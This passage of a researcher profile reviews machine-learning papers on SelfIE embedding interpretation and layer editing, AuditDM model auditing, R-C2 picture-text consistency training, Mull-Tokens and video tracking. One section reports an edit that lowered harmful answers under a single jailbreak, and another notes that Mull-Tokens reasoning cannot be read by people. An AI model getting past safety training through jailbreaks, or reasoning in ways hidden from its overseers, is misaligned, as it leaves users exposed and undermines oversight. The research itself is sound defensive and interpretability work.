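Both probabilities take the earlier words of the description as given. For example, the description might be "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". With invented numbers, "Mount" might have a probability of 0.60 with the embedding and 0.01 without it, for a score of 0.59. "Attraction" might have 0.80 and 0.78, because it is likely after "popular tourist" even without the embedding. Its score of 0.02 suggests that the model was just finishing the sentence. A low score doesn't prove this, because a word like "Everest" is likely after "Mount" whatever the embedding contains, and could score low even if the embedding is about Everest.

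Chen and colleagues cite Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, as concurrent work that also moves embeddings into a new run of a model to find out what they contain. Patchscopes is a general framework that also lets researchers transform the embedding before inserting it, whereas SelfIE inserts it unchanged. Chen and colleagues went on to use SelfIE's descriptions to edit the model.

### Are the descriptions faithful?

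The main test used TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games. Each of the 3,400 evaluation samples described some actions and objects, and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat had to choose between two possible states of one object, such as open and closed. The model received only the object's embedding, not the original description.

SelfIE recovered the correct state in 60 to 80% of cases, with better results for embeddings from later layers. It did about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled samples, without needing any itself. Smaller versions of LLaMA did worse, mostly because they often failed to pick one of the two options. When they did pick one, they were about as accurate as the large model.

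Chen and colleagues conclude that the descriptions are faithful to the information in the embeddings. But guessing between two options is right about 50% of the time, so 60% is a weak result and 80% a fairly good one. A model might also beat 50% without using the embedding if it has learned that doors in such games are usually closed. Asking the same question with no embedding inserted would help check for this.

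Open-ended descriptions are a bigger problem because there is no answer key to check them against. The describing model has its own knowledge and can turn a faint hint of a mountain into a fluent sentence about Everest. The word scores help show which words depend on the embedding, but a word can depend on it and still be a wrong guess about its meaning. The scores also don't establish that the model used the information when it answered the original prompt.

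### Editing a layer

The editing experiments give better evidence that the descriptions pick out something that matters. To change how a model treats an idea, Chen and colleagues first find an embedding whose description matches what they want. They then adjust the weights of a single layer so that its output for a given input moves towards that target:

loss = (target embedding − layer's output)²

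In one test, the prompt told LLaMA to value humans above aliens in a series of invented dilemmas. Before the edit, the model put humans first in all 100 test cases. After two small updates to layer 6, it treated humans and aliens equally in 96 of them. The same procedure had almost no effect when the embeddings were chosen at random instead of by their descriptions.

They also tried changing individual facts, and compared the results with ROME, an established method for editing facts in language models. SelfIE's edits produced the new answer for 58.4% of the original questions and 36.1% of rephrased ones, compared with 51.0% and 33.3% for ROME. ROME was slightly better at leaving unrelated facts unchanged. However, ROME was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the researchers could run it only on the last few layers of such a large model.

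A second method needs no target embedding. An evaluator, here LLaMA itself, labels the description harmful or harmless, and training steers the layer away from embeddings with harmful descriptions. The researchers trained on one dangerous request and tested 388 others, together with a jailbreak. The share of harmful answers fell from 89.1% to 4.4%, and the model still correctly answered about 96% of the factual questions it had got right before. They used the same jailbreak throughout, so the result doesn't show that the edited model would resist others.

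## Work at Rutgers and how he describes his aims, 2025 to 2026

On his website, Mao lists two PhD students, Yang Li and Zirui Zhang, and invites applications from other PhD students, interns and postdocs. Each student led a paper in 2026 with Mao as last author. In *R-C2*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the same answer whether they receive information as a picture or as text. In *LACE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model's parallel attempts at a problem share information while still in progress, and reported a gain of over 7 points in accuracy.

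The two Google papers from December 2025 are weaker evidence of Mao's own plans, because he is second of five authors on *Differences That Matter* and third of eight on *Mull-Tokens*, and Wen-Sheng Chu of Google is the last author of both. But *Differences That Matter* is the recent paper most directly relevant to whether a model can be trusted.

Mao's other work from 2025 includes EditLord, which learns general rules for editing code. He has also co-authored papers testing whether language models' safety training holds under attack.

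### Auditing models for weaknesses

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions, which may miss some of the model's weaknesses. Because the result is a single score, a retrained model can gain a point overall and still have become worse at something.

Liu and colleagues built AuditDM, which trains one model, the auditor, to find another model's mistakes. The models under audit are *multimodal* LLMs, which take images as well as text, and their task is to answer questions about a picture. Training goes like this:

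1. The auditor looks at an image and writes a question about it. It can also write a caption or an editing instruction, which an image generator turns into an altered picture.
2. The model under audit, called the target, answers a question about the original or altered picture. Several other models answer the same question.
3. If the other models agree with each other and the target's answer means something different, the attempt scores 1. If the target agrees with them, it scores 0.
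4. An update makes the auditor more likely to produce the kind of attempt that scored 1.

For the last step, the software compares each attempt with others in the same group:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two attempts out of eight expose a disagreement. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training pushes the auditor towards the successes and away from the failures. This form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, works even though nobody can calculate how a small change in a question's wording would affect the score.

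The auditor does something close to an adversarial attack, but its results are easier to learn from. A hundred failed questions about clocks show much more about what a model is bad at than a pattern of tiny pixel changes does.

There is no answer key, so Liu and colleagues assume that a question is probably answerable if the other models agree on an answer, and that the target is rarely right when all the others are wrong. When they checked these assumptions, they classed 81.3% of cases as real failures by the target, 11.5% as ambiguous questions and 7.2% as unanswerable ones. If these were the cases where the target disagreed with the rest, nearly a fifth of the apparent failures were due to faulty questions.

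The search did better in its main test, in which the researchers had the auditor make a new image-question pair from each of 20,000 pairs in a standard dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers, and people settled any disagreements between them. The target, PaliGemma2-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, got 91.1% of the new questions wrong. When the questions came from an untrained auditor that was only told to write ones models would find hard, the error rate was 21.4%. The training therefore taught the auditor something about its target that prompting did not.

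The 3-billion-parameter (3B) version of the model was weaker than the 28B version on general knowledge, reading clocks, comparing sizes and understanding signs. More surprisingly, the 28B version was worse at counting, recognising colours and judging emotions, and was more prone to describing things that weren't there. Some small edits to irrelevant objects also changed the 28B model's answer while the 3B model stayed correct. These comparisons come from questions chosen to be difficult, so they don't show that the larger model is worse at counting in everyday use.

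### Repairing the gaps

To repair a model, the researchers trained it further on the auditor's questions and pictures. Where a task already had labelled training data, they added one new example for each old one. The table gives results for five of the eight tasks they tried. Every model was trained on the task it was tested on, but only those in the middle column were also trained on AuditDM's examples.

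| Task | 3B model | 3B model with AuditDM | 28B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (VQAv2) | 84.8 | 86.7 | 85.8 |
| Outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 64.1 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| Diagrams (AI2D) | 76.0 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 73.6 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 54.0 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The repaired 3B model beat the 28B model on six of the eight tasks. Beating the 28B on charts was fairly easy, since the 10B version had also done it, with a score of 66.4.

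They used a different procedure for Gemma3-4B, a general-purpose model from Google. Starting from 1.3 million images without using any human labels, they trained an auditor, generated new examples, trained Gemma on them, and then repeated the whole cycle with a fresh auditor. Gemma improved on all eight benchmarks, from 67.6 to 75.0 on MMBench, for example, but only from 85.1 to 85.5 on POPE, a test for imagined objects. It overtook the 12B version on five of the eight. (The paper's introduction gives the new MMBench score as 73.8, but that is the 12B model's score in the results table.)

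The gain may come from examples that target Gemma's weaknesses. Training on the same images without AuditDM raised the MMBench score by only 2.0 points, compared with 7.4 with it, so the images alone can't explain the gain. But other models answer the new questions, and Gemma may be partly learning what those models know. It is hard to tell from these results how much each explanation contributes.

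The gains are also in benchmark scores, which the paper criticises for hiding specific weaknesses. A higher average on diagrams doesn't show whether the model can now read a clock. Running a new audit and comparing the failure rates for each weakness would test that more directly.

The researchers also tested each part of the method separately on three tasks: general questions, diagrams, and locating objects in a picture. Writing questions gave the largest gain on the first two but lowered the score on locating objects, where only editing the pictures helped. Generating whole new pictures helped on general questions but hurt on locating objects and on diagrams, which the image generator drew badly. Generating the new examples for Gemma took about five days on eight H100s, which are high-end AI chips. A company like Google can afford that, but it is a significant expense for a university group.

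### Making pictures and text agree

R-C2, which appeared at CVPR in 2026, also uses disagreement as a training signal, but the disagreement is between answers from the same model. In one example, a model had to find a body spray under $15 with 12 reviews on a shopping page. It picked one product when given a screenshot and another when given the page's code.

A common way to train a model without labels is to have it answer the same question many times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. If the model is usually wrong, this reinforces the mistake. If its answers from pictures conflict with its answers from text, the most frequent answer may be close to arbitrary.

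Zhang, Dong and their co-authors instead start from an answer and have the model write a question that would have that answer, once from the picture and once from the text. The model then answers each question from both sources, which makes four routes, two of which switch between picture and text. It earns a reward of 1 for each route that leads back to the starting answer and 0 otherwise. This is close to Mao's 2023 defence against attacks on images, which also relied on a model giving consistent results for different versions of the same input.

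An advantage of working backwards is that the starting answer doesn't have to be right for the original question. If the model wrongly answers "2013", it can still write a new question to which 2013 is the correct answer. However, a vague or very easy question might lead back to the starting answer without teaching the model much.

The largest gain was on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. With a 3B model, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 76.7% on text and from 76.0% to 83.3% on pictures, an average gain of 7.6 points, as given in the abstract. Across all seven datasets, R-C2 averaged 70.3% on text and 79.5% on pictures. Voting over both kinds of answer, a simpler method, averaged 68.8% and 77.7%, so it achieved most of the improvement on text but not on pictures.

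The paper presents the reward as label-free, and the method can start from the model's own answers. But the paper compares starting points on two datasets, and on both, its main results match the runs that started from the datasets' correct answers. On A-OKVQA, which tests everyday knowledge, starting from the model's own answers gave 71.6% on text and 87.3% on pictures, which is better than no training but worse than voting, at 74.2% and 87.7%. On shopping pages, starting from the model's own answers beat voting. The method can work without labels, but some of its reported lead probably comes from starting with the correct answers.

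### Using what models represent internally

Like SelfIE, the remaining two papers deal with what a model's internal representations contain. They focus more on using this information than on explaining it.

LLMs often work through a problem by writing out the steps, which is awkward for visual puzzles such as jigsaws. Ray and colleagues gave a 7B model 20 extra tokens, called Mull-Tokens, to use as scratch space before it answers. They first trained each token to represent a step from a worked solution, either a word or a picture. They then trained the model on final answers only, without restricting what the tokens represented. A final round of reinforcement learning improved the results slightly.

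Average accuracy on spatial reasoning tests was 54.0%, against 50.9% for the same model trained to answer directly. On jigsaws it was 74.7% against 58.7%, the 16-point gain reported in the abstract. However, a version that reasoned in writing reached 72.0% on jigsaws, so the gain over ordinary written reasoning was only 2.7 points.

People can't read Mull-Tokens, which matters if someone wants to check how the model reached an answer. Ray and colleagues suggest having the model write an explanation as well, and argue that this keeps the accuracy benefit. But at least in this experiment, most of the gain disappeared with the explanation added, and average accuracy was 51.1%, barely above answering directly.

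In the video paper, on which Mao is last author, Zhang and colleagues track objects using features that a video generator learned as a by-product. They add heavy noise to a video, pass it through the generator once, and save the network's internal features. These features mostly capture motion at this noise level and appearance at lower levels. The tracker combines the motion features with appearance features from an image generator. Given an object's outline in the first frame, it labels each pixel in later frames by finding the most similar pixels in earlier ones.

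The new method beat recent self-supervised trackers by up to 6 points on DAVIS-2017, a standard benchmark. In a simpler test, it could tell two identical moving balls apart, while three earlier methods confused them. The comparison leaves out trackers trained on human labels, such as Meta's SAM 2, which learned from 35.5 million labelled outlines.

### How he describes his aims

According to his Mila profile, which lists him as an assistant professor at McGill, Mao aims to build robust models that generalise, by training machines to "integrate context through interaction and reasoning". The profile also lists language, robotics, causal inference and human-centred AI as interests.

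Mao's Rutgers homepage is more of a list of subjects. He writes that his research "spans large (vision) language models, computer vision, and AI trustworthiness", but doesn't define trustworthiness. Language, previously a side interest, now comes first, and the description no longer includes context, robotics or causal inference.

The older description still fits the newer work quite well. R-C2 uses the natural match between a picture and its text much as his thesis used the match between two views of a photo, and LACE is about interaction and reasoning. He seems to have changed the models he studies more than the underlying idea.

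Two of his co-written papers also raise concerns about AI misuse and unreliability. The introduction to the Raidar paper names phishing, propaganda and academic dishonesty as harms that machine-written text could cause. The R-C2 paper warns that contradictory answers could be a critical failure in systems that read documents, navigate websites or act on a user's behalf.

Mao appears to have no public talks, interviews or grant abstracts about AI risk or governance more broadly, so his views on them are unknown.
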